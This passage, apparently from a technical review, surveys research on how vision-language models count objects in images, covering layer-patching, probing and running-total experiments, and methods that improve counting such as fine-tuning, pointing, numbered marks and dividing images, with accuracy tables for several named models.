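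Many of the counting heads are also important for other tasks. The researchers found the twenty most important heads for each of several tasks, then measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in both sets. The overlap between counting and tasks that involve reasoning was above one third, which means that they shared at least ten of the twenty heads. Two random sets of twenty would share about half a head on average. The model used largely different heads to recognise colours. So the "counting circuit" seems to be a general circuit for answering questions about images, which the model also uses to count.

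### Separate clusters for one to four dots

Che and colleagues also looked for the break near four by plotting the vectors for the dot images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. Images with one, two, three and four dots each formed an isolated cluster, while the clusters for larger numbers increasingly overlapped. The researchers present this as a mechanistic explanation of subitizing in these models.

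The overlap appears where the model starts to make mistakes. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B is always right on one to four dots, its overall accuracy of 76 percent implies about 60 percent on five to ten. But a single estimator whose noise grows with the number of dots would produce a similar pattern. t-SNE can also exaggerate gaps and hide small differences that a linear probe could use. Alghisi and colleagues' probes, for example, distinguished one to nine objects almost perfectly at the last layer of several models. The clusters show that small numbers are easier to tell apart inside the model, but not that a separate mechanism handles them.

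The same researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contained $K$ objects, yes or no, for every $K$ from 0 to 100. When the image showed a few clearly visible objects, the model said yes only to a narrow range of numbers. In harder scenes the range widened and became unstable, which noisy estimation would also produce.

### Whether the model keeps a running total

The handover experiment replaces all image tokens at once, so it can't show how the count builds up across them. Hosein Hasani and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5 on images of one to nine shapes, each the size of one patch, and compared these models with text models that counted words in lists such as "apple, apple, apple".

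Their tool, CountScope, uses the model itself to test which number can be extracted from a single object's vectors. The researchers give the model a simple input with a placeholder object and a question about how many objects there are. They then replace the placeholder's vectors with those of one object from another image, and the model's answer is the extracted number. Unlike a probe, CountScope needs no training on correct counts.

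In text, the result looks like a running total. The first "apple" yields 1, the second 2, and so on up to 9, and the matching number has a probability of at least 0.84 each time. The table gives the results for up to five objects in images, in reading order from top left to bottom right.

| Position of the object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes: probability of the matching number | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
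| Simple shapes: most likely number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Photographs: probability of the matching number | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Photographs: most likely number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The numbers rise from object to object in images too, but much less cleanly. In photographs they also fall behind the true count after the third object, with the fourth most often yielding 3 and the fifth 4. A model that output such a total would undercount, as most models do on large sets.

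These numbers alone aren't proof that the model counts. An object near the bottom right is usually one of the last in reading order, so its location partly predicts its position in the sequence. The vision encoder also processes the whole image before the decoder starts, so an object's vector may contain information about all the others. Hasani and colleagues found that blank background tokens often carry more information about the total than object tokens do. On the largest images, background tokens gave the correct total a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for object tokens.

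A better test moves part of one count into another. The researchers took the last $k$ objects of a source image and put their vectors in place of the first $k$ objects of a target image. A serial counter, which adds one to the total it finds at the previous object, should continue from the source's total and arrive at

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k.$$

If the source has five objects, the target has four and two are moved, the answer would be 7. A model that works out each object's position afresh from all the objects before it would still treat the third object in the target as the third.

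The answers shifted towards the serial prediction but did not consistently reach it. When the researchers moved one object in Qwen2.5-VL, the model assigned a probability of 0.24 to the predicted answer and 0.56 to the target's original answer. When they moved three objects, the probabilities were 0.54 and 0.27. Something like a running total therefore passes from object to object, but a strictly serial counter should continue correctly after a single object is moved.

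Hasani and colleagues also swapped the last objects of two images. If the new object came from an image with more objects, the model tended to give that image's total. If it came from an image with fewer, the answer tended to be one less than before. They infer that the model outputs the largest running total stored anywhere in the image, rather than adding up the objects at the end.

A serial counter would need more layers for larger numbers, because the model updates all positions in a layer at the same time, and the update for one object can't use the previous object's new total until the next layer. The researchers found that larger numbers do emerge in later layers. In images with nine objects, the number 1 became readable at around layer 5 and the number 9 at around layer 16, or about 1.4 layers per additional object. If the number has to be ready by layer 22, where Che and colleagues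 found the handover largely complete in the same model, the total could reach about 13 at that rate.

By that rough calculation, a shortage of layers would explain failures beyond 13 objects better than the errors that begin at five. The layers might also be refining an estimate step by step instead of counting objects serially. Such a network would still settle on large numbers later, because telling eight from nine takes more precision than telling one from two.

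*Getting to the Point* (2026) provides independent evidence that larger numbers take more layers. Its patching experiments used models fine-tuned to count up to nine objects. In models trained to answer directly, the image tokens kept their influence for more layers when there were more objects. In models trained to point to each object before giving the total, the image tokens lost their influence at about the same layer for every number. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was an exception. When it answered directly, it needed fewer layers for one object but about the same number of layers for any larger set, which doesn't fit a counter that takes one step per object.

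The timing of the handover is not settled either. In another experiment, Hasani and colleagues tried to make, for example, a third object act like a sixth by adding the average difference between the vectors of third and sixth objects to its vector. Doing this only in layers 21 to 26 still moved Qwen2.5-VL's answer part of the way, although according to Che and colleagues, the image tokens should have little influence by those layers. The two groups used different images and measures, but image tokens probably keep more influence in late layers than the handover curve suggests.

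In one experiment that went beyond ten objects, the researchers drew lines dividing images of 10 to 20 objects into four regions and asked the model only for the total. The lines raised accuracy from 10 to 50 percent, while letting the model reason in text without them raised it only to 15 percent. CountScope also found the correct number for each region more often with the lines, which suggests that the model starts a new count in every region.

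This improvement is hard to reconcile with a model that reports its largest running total. If the count restarts in each region, the largest total is the number of objects in the fullest region, and the model would answer about 5 for an image of 15. To answer correctly, it would also have to add the four regional totals. Either it can do this in a way the exchange experiments didn't reveal, or the lines help for another reason, such as making each object easier to locate.

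The evidence supports the view that the models keep a rough running total in images of up to about five objects. Their total is much more exact in text, which suggests that the decoder can keep count when its input is clearly separated into items.

### Numbers that can be read but have no effect

Patching and probing can give opposite results for the same vector. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a twelve-layer vision transformer they trained to count one to ten black shapes. The model has no language component, and its answer comes from the CLS token, a summary token that represents no particular image patch and collects information from the other tokens.

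In one pair of images, the first shows a square and a rectangle and the second shows only the square. In the early layers, moving the rectangle's vectors into the one-object image changed the answer from one to two. In the middle layers, moving the square's vector from the two-object image had the same effect, although the square looks identical in both images. By then, the square's vector contained information about the rest of its image. In the final layers, only moving the summary token's vector changed the answer.

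Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the total from these tokens:

| Layers | Total readable from an object token | Object token changes the answer | Total readable from the summary token | Summary token changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | poorly | yes, if it adds or removes an object | poorly | no |
| Middle | weakly | yes | yes, above 90% | no |
| Final | yes, above 90% | no | yes | yes |

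Object tokens affect the answer in the middle layers, where a probe can barely read the total from them. They no longer affect it by the later layers, where a probe can read the total almost perfectly. When the researchers moved the rectangle's middle-layer vectors from a three-object image into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose from one to two but never to three. Moving them from a four-object image also gave two. The vectors seem to indicate that there are more objects, but not how many. The researchers report the same pattern in all 20 pairs they tested.

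A token may be part of the computation even if replacing it doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers the summary token already contains the total, but later layers keep adding information from object tokens that still describe the original image, and this can override the replacement. Replacing one token may also have little effect if many others hold the same information.

The same mismatch seems to exist in a full vision-language model. In a separate experiment, Che and colleagues averaged the vectors of the object tokens at each layer and trained a probe to read the number from the average. The probe's accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23. They cite this rise as support for the handover, but in those same layers, replacing the image tokens stops changing the answer. The decoder only passes information forwards, from the image to the text after it, so a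 number that becomes readable at layer 23 comes too late for most of the handover.

### Redirecting attention to the objects

If models miscount because they pay too little attention to the objects, directing more attention to them should help. Sengupta and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B without retraining either model. They used a segmentation model to find the image tokens that cover objects, and changed the decoder's attention weights during the run. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, the new weight is

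$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{m_j A_{ij}}{\sum_k m_k A_{ik}},$$

where $m_j$ is 2 for object tokens, 0.5 for background tokens and 1 for text. They also tried simpler changes that ignore where the objects are, such as doubling the weight of every image token.

The table gives exact accuracy, then the average error as a share of the true count. The synthetic images have textured backgrounds, and the photographs come from FSC-147.

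| Change to attention | Qwen, synthetic | Kimi, synthetic | Qwen, photographs | Kimi, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% / 0.08 | 32% / 0.14 | 22% / 0.17 | 16% / 0.30 |
| All image tokens doubled, every layer | 7% / 0.25 | 16% / 0.35 | 23% / 0.19 | 20% / 0.35 |
| Objects up, background down, early layers | 36% / 0.08 | 29% / 0.15 | 20% / 0.16 | 18% / 0.34 |
| Objects up, background down, middle layers | 10% / 0.30 | 24% / 0.22 | 12% / 0.23 | 16% / 0.28 |
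| Objects up, background down, late layers | 35% / 0.07 | 30% / 0.16 | 26% / 0.17 | 14% / 0.30 |

Sengupta and colleagues regard the version for late layers as one of the most reliable, but its gains are small. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 2 points on synthetic images and 4 on photographs, and lowered Kimi's by 2 points on both. The accuracies on photographs look like fractions of about 50 images, so a gain of 4 points would be two photographs. Boosting attention to all image tokens in the middle layers produced the largest gain in the experiment, 12 points for Kimi on photographs, but reduced Kimi's accuracy on synthetic images from 32 to 17 percent.

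The losses in accuracy are more informative than the gains. Changing the middle layers cut Qwen's accuracy on synthetic images by two thirds, even though the change directed attention to the objects. These layers include those where Che and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B transfers the number, so the change may have disrupted that transfer. However, the middle group also has about twice as many layers as the early or late group, which could explain much of the difference.

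The averaging argument from the theory of attention suggests why more focus on objects might not help. Take a head that outputs $n/(n+c)$ for $n$ objects, where $c$ is the total weight of the background. Doubling the weight of the objects and halving that of the background turns this into

$$\frac{2n}{2n+c/2} = \frac{4n}{4n+c},$$

which is the output that $4n$ objects used to give. Later layers that learned to interpret the old outputs would take five objects for twenty. The actual errors were much smaller, so real models don't depend on a single head of this kind. But the example shows that a model may need its usual balance between objects and background to count, as the information that Hasani and colleagues found in background tokens also suggests.

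Sengupta and colleagues also compared models' attention in images with fewer than 10 objects and in those with more than 30. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL, the overlap between attention and objects followed similar patterns in both sets of images, although the errors were much larger with more than 30 objects. The overlap should have been lower in the crowded images if attention had missed most of the objects. The measure cannot show whether a model represents each object separately, because attention spread across a whole group can also overlap well with the objects in it.

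### Tracing correct and incorrect counts

Most of this tracing uses ten or fewer objects and follows counts that the model gets right. In Che and colleagues' layer experiments, a pair counts toward the overwrite rate only if the answer switches to the true number in the other image. If the model would have called seven dots "six", inserting those seven dots can't produce the expected switch. The handover therefore describes how a correct count reaches the answer, and a wrong count may or may not reach it the same way.

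Hasani and colleagues set the vectors of the image tokens to zero and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell for each number. The table compares these drops with the accuracy of the rounding estimator from earlier sections, here with a Weber fraction of 0.085.

| Number of objects | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability without the image tokens | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
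| Accuracy of the estimator | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The probability of the correct answer can't fall by more than its starting value, so the drops probably shrink because that value was lower for larger sets. They decline smoothly, roughly as they would with a single noisy estimate, with no sudden change at four or five. Setting the prompt tokens to zero instead lowered the probability by at most 0.11 at any number, so even at nine objects the model's information about the number still comes mainly from the image tokens.

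These figures combine images that the model counted correctly with those it miscounted, and Qwen2.5-VL was right on only 31 to 44 percent of Hasani and colleagues' images when all the shapes were the same. The percentages are multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from just 36 images.

The other experiments don't make this comparison either. Huang and Chang used a model that counts perfectly, so it has no failures to trace. Pang and colleagues hid individual stones from their small model only on boards within the range it had learned. El-Shangiti and colleagues turned some wrong answers into right ones, but they had to know the right number to choose which direction to push.

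A more direct test would use pairs of images with the same number of objects, where the model counts one image correctly and miscounts the other. Suppose both show seven dots and the model answers seven for one and six for the other. CountScope could read the running total at each dot in the miscounted image. If the total reaches seven, the model failed to transfer the count correctly to the last prompt token. If it stops at six, the model missed a dot or merged two before that transfer, and replacing that dot's vectors with those from the other image should correct the answer.

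## Repairs by training, pointing and step-by-step counting

If a repair changes only one thing and counting improves, that thing was probably part of the problem. But most attempted repairs change several things at once. For example, a model that points to each object before giving a total handles the objects one at a time, writes down its progress and runs its network many more times than a model that answers immediately. The most useful results therefore come from experiments that remove one part of a repair and keep the rest.

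### Training on dots and polygons

Che and colleagues tried to strengthen the attention heads they had identified by causal tracing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 8,000 synthetic images, half with black dots and half with coloured polygons, with the same number of images for each count from 1 to 10. They trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, and computed the loss only on the number in the answer.

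They combined this with a penalty that steers attention towards the objects. Since they had drawn the images, they knew the centre $c_k$ of every object and could set a target weight for each image patch $p$:

$$g(p) \propto \sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-c_k\rVert^2}{2}\right).$$

Distances are in patches, so the target $g(p)$ is high on an object and close to zero a few patches away. Let $q(p)$ be the share of a layer's image attention that goes to patch $p$, averaged over heads. The penalty is $-\sum_p g(p)\log q(p)$, which is smallest when $q$ matches $g$. The researchers applied it in layer 2 and layers 18 to 22. They also sharpened the attention of the counting heads by scaling up their scores before the softmax, which needs no training.

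The table gives accuracy in percent as they added each part. The last column averages three general tests of visual reasoning.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Computer-generated photographs | PixMo-Count | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 79.8 | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| With the attention penalty | 82.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| With sharpened heads as well | 84.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 |

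Plain fine-tuning accounted for just over half of the gain on both sets of photographs and about two thirds of the gain on the general tests. Sharpening the heads added 0.8 points on PixMo-Count, which is four or five photographs if the test used all 540 in the standard test set. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on evenly distributed numbers than for the importance of particular heads.

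The training set included no photographs, so the model can't have learned to recognise new kinds of objects. It probably got better at counting objects it could already detect. That fits the view that web captions give models too little practice with larger numbers. The model still miscounted more than a third of the PixMo-Count photographs, and practice with plain shapes can't teach it whether to count a reflection or a half-hidden object.

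Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.4 points on the computer-generated photographs and 8.2 on PixMo-Count, while LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 5.8 on the photographs and 0.8 on PixMo-Count. LLaVA's off-by-one accuracy on the photographs rose much more, from 66 to 91 percent. Che and colleagues score a reply without a number as −1, so the training may mainly have taught LLaVA to reply with a number.

The attention penalty helped a little, whereas accuracy fell when Sengupta and colleagues took a trained model and redirected attention in its middle layers toward objects. When the penalty is applied during training, later layers can adapt to the changed attention. The penalty is also less restrictive, because it applies to the average over heads and ignores attention to text. Individual heads can still attend to the background, which they may need to represent the number.

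### Learning to point first

*Getting to the Point* compares two kinds of training on the same images and questions. Some models learned to state the number of objects directly, while others learned to write the coordinates of every object before giving the total. The training images showed one to nine plain shapes.

The models trained to answer directly were right on 93 to 99.8 percent of new images with one to nine shapes, up from 67 to 87 percent before training. So these models have no unavoidable limit near four, and neither dividing the image into patches nor averaging by attention prevents them from counting nine plain shapes in a single pass.

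The test on 10 to 18 shapes measures how much of this skill extends beyond the trained numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the last column, a program counted the coordinates the model wrote and ignored the model's stated total.

| Model | Untrained, direct | Untrained, pointing | Trained, direct | Trained, pointing | Coordinates counted by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.7 | 3.0 | 30.9 | 19.4 | 80.2 |
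| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.4 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 46.2 | 95.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 19.2 | 9.3 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.8 | 24.4 | 45.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 |

Direct training barely helped on counts above nine, adding about 10 points for three models and nothing for InternVL3.5. The models had learned to name only the numbers that appeared in their training, much like the small Go model that counted perfectly up to 49 and failed at 50.

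Pointing extended much further, but some models could not correctly count the points they had listed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote the right number of coordinates for 80 percent of the images but stated the right total for only 19 percent. Every total in its training had a single digit, which may have made it less likely to produce two-digit totals.

When the researchers replaced each coordinate with an irrelevant token, every model did worse on the larger sets, which suggests that the coordinates are more than tally marks. They also record which objects the model has already counted, so they may help it find the next one. Further tests suggest that the trained models mainly use the written coordinates, and largely ignore the image, when they compute the total.

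Asking four untrained models to point lowered the accuracy of each. The accuracy of a fifth model, Gemma 4 E4B, also fell, from 22 to 17 percent. Pointing helps only if a model can point accurately.

The benefit is smaller on real photographs of objects that researchers placed in a scene one by one. With up to ten objects, models trained to point were right 76 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 75 percent for models trained to answer directly.

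### Asking for positions in the prompt

Larger commercial models may be able to point without extra training. In *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to count up to 40 objects in three ways: giving only the total, labelling every object first, or drawing a box around every object and labelling it first.

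On SolidCount, a set of rendered scenes with 8 to 40 coloured solids, the choice of prompt explained roughly 29 percent of the variation in Claude's accuracy and 11 percent in Gemini's. Both did better with boxes, while GPT-5 showed no significant difference. On FSC-147 photographs, only Gemini improved, and the prompt explained about 1 percent of the variation. Deng and colleagues, who measured undercounting in aerial photographs, also found no significant gain for Qwen3-VL-8B when it listed up to 20 objects before counting. When asked for a box around each object, the model produced long, useless lists.

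Hou and colleagues compared the models with three systems built only for counting. The table shows exact accuracy, then mean absolute error, with each vision-language model's results taken from its best prompt.

| System | FSC-147 photographs | SolidCount |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% / 2.4 | 80% / 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% / 3.4 | 61% / 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20% / 3.5 | 21% / 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23% / 3.7 | 30% / 1.7 |
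| T2ICount (specialized) | 38% / 3.7 | 3% / 68 |
| TFOC (specialized) | 14% / 7.8 | 3% / 192 |
| PseCo (specialized) | 1% / 32 | 6% / 254 |

Gemini beat every specialized counter, but one of those counters, T2ICount, gave the exact count on the photographs more often than the other three vision-language models did. The photographs therefore contain enough visible information for better counts than most of the models gave. T2ICount may have an advantage on these photographs because researchers commonly train such counters on photographs from the same collection.

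The specialized systems failed badly on SolidCount, where they counted the squares of some scenes' checkerboard backgrounds as objects. PseCo's average error was 101 on plain grey fabric and 406 on the checkerboard, whereas Gemini's changed only from 0.71 to 0.76. A specialized counter has to distinguish objects from other separate shapes, just as a general model does.

Gemini also counted better when the solids differed. Its accuracy, averaged over the prompts, was 70 percent with mixed shapes and 53 percent with one shape. The mixed objects may have interfered less with each other, as the binding hypothesis predicts, or names like "red cone" and "blue cube" may simply be better labels than eight identical names.

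### Numbered marks placed by the model

Jia and colleagues let models mark objects on the image. In each step, the model gives coordinates, and a program draws a numbered dot at each one. The model then receives the marked image with a prompt to check for missed objects and double marks. It can call the program up to six times before answering. The program can't detect objects, so the placement of every mark depends on the model.

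The study used nine models and 682 images. The next table shows how marking changed exact accuracy compared with a one-line answer, in percentage points, on the 240 images given to all nine models. An asterisk means the 95 percent interval excludes zero. Pointing error is the typical distance between a mark and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

| Model | Pointing error | Dot arrays | FSC-147 | PixMo-Count |
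|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | −6 | −7 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | +14* | −1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | −12 | +7 | +13* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | −14* | +6 | −4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | −26* | −2 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | −10 | −3 | +8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | −16* | −3 | +1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | −30* | 0 | −1 |

On photographs, only Qwen3-VL-32B improved reliably, with its accuracy on PixMo-Count rising from 66 to 79 percent. On dot arrays, Flash-Lite improved and four models clearly got worse. No model changed reliably on the dense FSC-147 photographs.

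Pointing error explains many of the losses. On a canvas 768 pixels wide, GPT-5 mini's error is about 31 pixels, while most of the dots have a radius of 14 pixels. So even its typical successful mark lands outside the dot, and in a crowded image it may be closer to a neighbouring one. Pointing error doesn't explain every loss, though, since Qwen3-VL-8B locates dots about as accurately as Gemini 3.1 Pro and still lost 14 points.

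The choice of images also affects the result. On all 272 images in the main dot collection, Qwen3-VL-32B gained 7 points instead of losing 12, but its mean absolute error rose from 1.6 to 17.5. In a few images, it continued a series of coordinates far past the last dot. Flash-Lite made the clearest progress on plain dots, where marks extended its exact-counting range from 7 to 20.

Seeing the marks seems to contribute little to accuracy. Listing coordinates without seeing them drawn was at least as accurate as marking in 11 of 15 comparisons. On FSC-147, however, Flash-Lite listed 62 points with no object nearby for every 100 objects when it could not see the points drawn, compared with 25 when it could.

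### Where the marks go wrong

Jia and colleagues matched each mark to the nearest available object within a set distance. An object without a mark is an omission, a second mark on an object is a duplicate, and a mark with no object nearby is a phantom. For every 100 objects in FSC-147, Flash-Lite missed 38 and made about 4 duplicates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 and made 2 duplicates. In dense scenes, models that can point mostly make omissions, which is consistent with their tendency to undercount.

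Some of these omissions probably come from misplaced marks. A mark that lands too far from its object counts as a phantom, and the object counts as an omission. Flash-Lite placed roughly 91 marks per 100 objects, including about 25 phantoms. Even if every phantom was meant for an omitted object, the model skipped at least 13 of the 38 objects counted as omissions, though it may have skipped far fewer than 38.

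Jia and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the marks by secretly removing one correct mark after the model's first call and renumbering the others. Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the object again in 84 percent of cases, Flash-Lite in 57 percent and GPT-5 mini in 33 percent. The final answers of the two Gemini models matched the number of visible marks in 84 and 87 percent of cases and almost never matched the number of marks the model had originally placed. The researchers conclude that models with precise pointing read their answers from the marks.

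The cases where a model repaired the damage can't establish that its answer relies on the marks, because the visible marks then usually add up to the number it would have given anyway. Qwen3-VL-8B is a clearer case. On photographs, it restored the missing mark only 15 percent of the time, but its answer matched the visible marks 98 percent of the time, so it was using the marks without checking them against the objects.

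The experiment shows that the marks can determine a model's answer, but not that the model counts them in the image. According to the instructions, the answer is normally the number of correctly placed marks. After each call, the program also returned text listing the numbers it had drawn, so a model could copy the last number from that message.

Another condition allowed only one mark per call, with a limit of 80 calls. Flash-Lite's phantoms on dot arrays fell from 22 to 6 per 100 objects, but it stopped early more often and its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 68 percent of the dots unmarked and still gave the right total for 85 percent of the images. It can't have relied only on the visible marks to count in those runs.

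### Counting in a different order

Counting correctly gives the same total from left to right as from right to left. Jia and colleagues asked models to mark the dots in 68 arrays in reading order and in reverse. They also repeated each request, because a model may give two different answers to the same one.

| Model | Same total, same order | Same total, opposite orders | Extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
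| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65% | 13% | 51 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40% | 24% | 15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65% | 44% | 22 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 87% | 86% | 1 point |

The reverse order was harder in itself, and Flash-Lite's accuracy dropped from 60 to 47 percent. The researchers therefore also rotated the arrays by 180 degrees and asked for normal reading order, so that the model reached the same dots in reverse. Flash-Lite lost no accuracy, but its totals for the rotated and unrotated arrays disagreed about 10 percentage points more often than its totals from repeated runs did. The extra disagreement was 35 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

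The total depends on the route, which a limit on the number of objects can't explain. The weaker models may place marks less accurately in some parts of the image, or lose track at different points along the way. *Getting to the Point* also found that some models point better in some regions than others.

### Written reasoning beyond 80 dots

Writing out the steps can shorten a strong model's exact-counting range. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a range of 150 dots when it reasoned out of the user's view and gave a one-line answer. When Jia and colleagues asked it to think step by step in its reply, the range fell to 80. Gemini 3.1 Pro's range stayed at 150.

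In six of its 30 replies for images with 80 to 200 dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted row by row, and all six totals were right. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. Eight of those 24 totals were exact, and the average across all 24 was about seven dots too low.

Adding estimates is an unreliable way to get an exact total. If a model divides an image into six regions and has an 83 percent chance of being exactly right in each, all six are right only about a third of the time. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but if the model tends to undercount every region, the errors add up. Written steps don't prove that a model counted, because some of the numbers may be estimates.

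The perfect score for row-by-row counting may depend partly on the images. Half of the arrays with 80 or more dots were nearly regular grids, where rows are easy to follow. The model may have counted by rows when the dots were easy to count and estimated when they were scattered.

The effect of written reasoning varied even more among weaker models. On the shared dot arrays, it raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36 to 58 percent but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52 to 22 percent. Both should have improved if the only problem were that models answer too quickly.

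### Dividing the image

A program can divide the image and add the model's answers for the parts, rather than asking the model to organise its own count. *LVLM-Count* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Ghofrani and Fountoulakis, 2024) does this without cutting through objects. An existing detector finds the relevant area and the likely objects, and a segmentation model outlines the objects. A path-finding algorithm then draws dividing lines around the outlines, and the vision-language model counts the objects in each part.

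The detour matters because a straight cut can split an object, which the model may then count twice. In Jia and colleagues' version, the parts overlapped and a program removed points that nearly coincided. On PixMo-Count, where many objects are larger than the overlap, the totals averaged 9.9 for photographs that averaged 6.0 objects. Flash-Lite's accuracy on FSC-147 fell to 3 percent, partly because it reported objects in empty parts.

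Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues report better counts on all the datasets they tested, including difficult photographs of penguins. They set the detector to accept even doubtful objects, because a false detection only moves a dividing line. They removed the outlines before the model counted. The method still helped when they dropped the detector and outlined everything in the scene. The outside software helps separate the objects but doesn't supply the count.

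Deng and colleagues modelled how much a division should help. If a view contains $n$ objects, the model's average answer is about

$$c(n)=a\,n^{\gamma}, \qquad c(0)=s,$$

where $\gamma$ is below 1 when larger sets lead to larger undercounts, and $s$ is the number of objects the model reports in an empty view. Dividing the objects equally among $K$ parts multiplies the total answer by $K^{1-\gamma}$.

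The estimates for Qwen3-VL-8B are $a=1.36$, $\gamma=0.76$ and $s=1.56$. With these values, the model would answer about 38 for a view of 80 objects. Splitting the view into four parts with 20 objects each would raise the total to about 53, still short of 80. If a view had only three objects, all in one corner, the model would count almost five nonexistent objects across the three empty parts.

This is why Deng and colleagues divide a view only when the model's answer exceeds five, or when it answers zero for a view shown at reduced resolution. On a test set of aerial photographs, the median error was 50 percent of the true number with a single view, 33 percent with this rule and 30 percent with a fixed grid of 16 parts. But with one to five objects, the fixed grid overcounted by an average of 136 percent, while the rule undercounted by 15 percent, the same as a single view.

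Dividing a view also enlarges the objects in it. For views of more than 160 objects, the answers roughly doubled after one division, although the formula predicted an increase of about 30 percent. The researchers attribute the extra increase to objects that were too small to see in the undivided view. When they fitted the formula to views of one size at a time, $\gamma$ was closer to 1, so part of the apparent effect of number came from the size of the view.

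### Several explanations for one improvement

A serial procedure can improve counting for many reasons, even when it works exactly as intended.

| What the procedure changes | Problem it could relieve |
|---|---|
| The model deals with fewer objects at once | Interference between objects, or averaging by attention |
| The text holds the positions or the running total | The lack of a reliable internal tally |
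| The network runs once for every new token | Too few layers to count serially in one pass |
| Each step involves a small number | Too few training examples of large numbers |
| A crop shows each object at a larger size | Objects that are too small for the visual tokens |

If pointing or division improves a model's counting, we still can't tell which of these problems the model had. We can't conclude that it lacks human-like subitizing either, since people also count large sets more accurately when they count the items one by one.

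Hasani and colleagues raised accuracy by drawing dividing lines on images. The objects were no larger and the model still answered for the whole image, so better resolution can't explain the gain. But resolution was clearly part of the problem in Deng and colleagues' aerial photographs, where undercounting was much smaller in enlarged views.

The training experiments in *Getting to the Point* isolate two other problems. Direct training made single-pass counting almost perfect up to nine, so practice with those numbers was enough on plain images. When a program counted the coordinates Qwen2.5-VL-3B had listed, accuracy on 10 to 18 objects rose from 19 to 80 percent with the same images and the same list, so on most of those images the model made its error after locating the objects.
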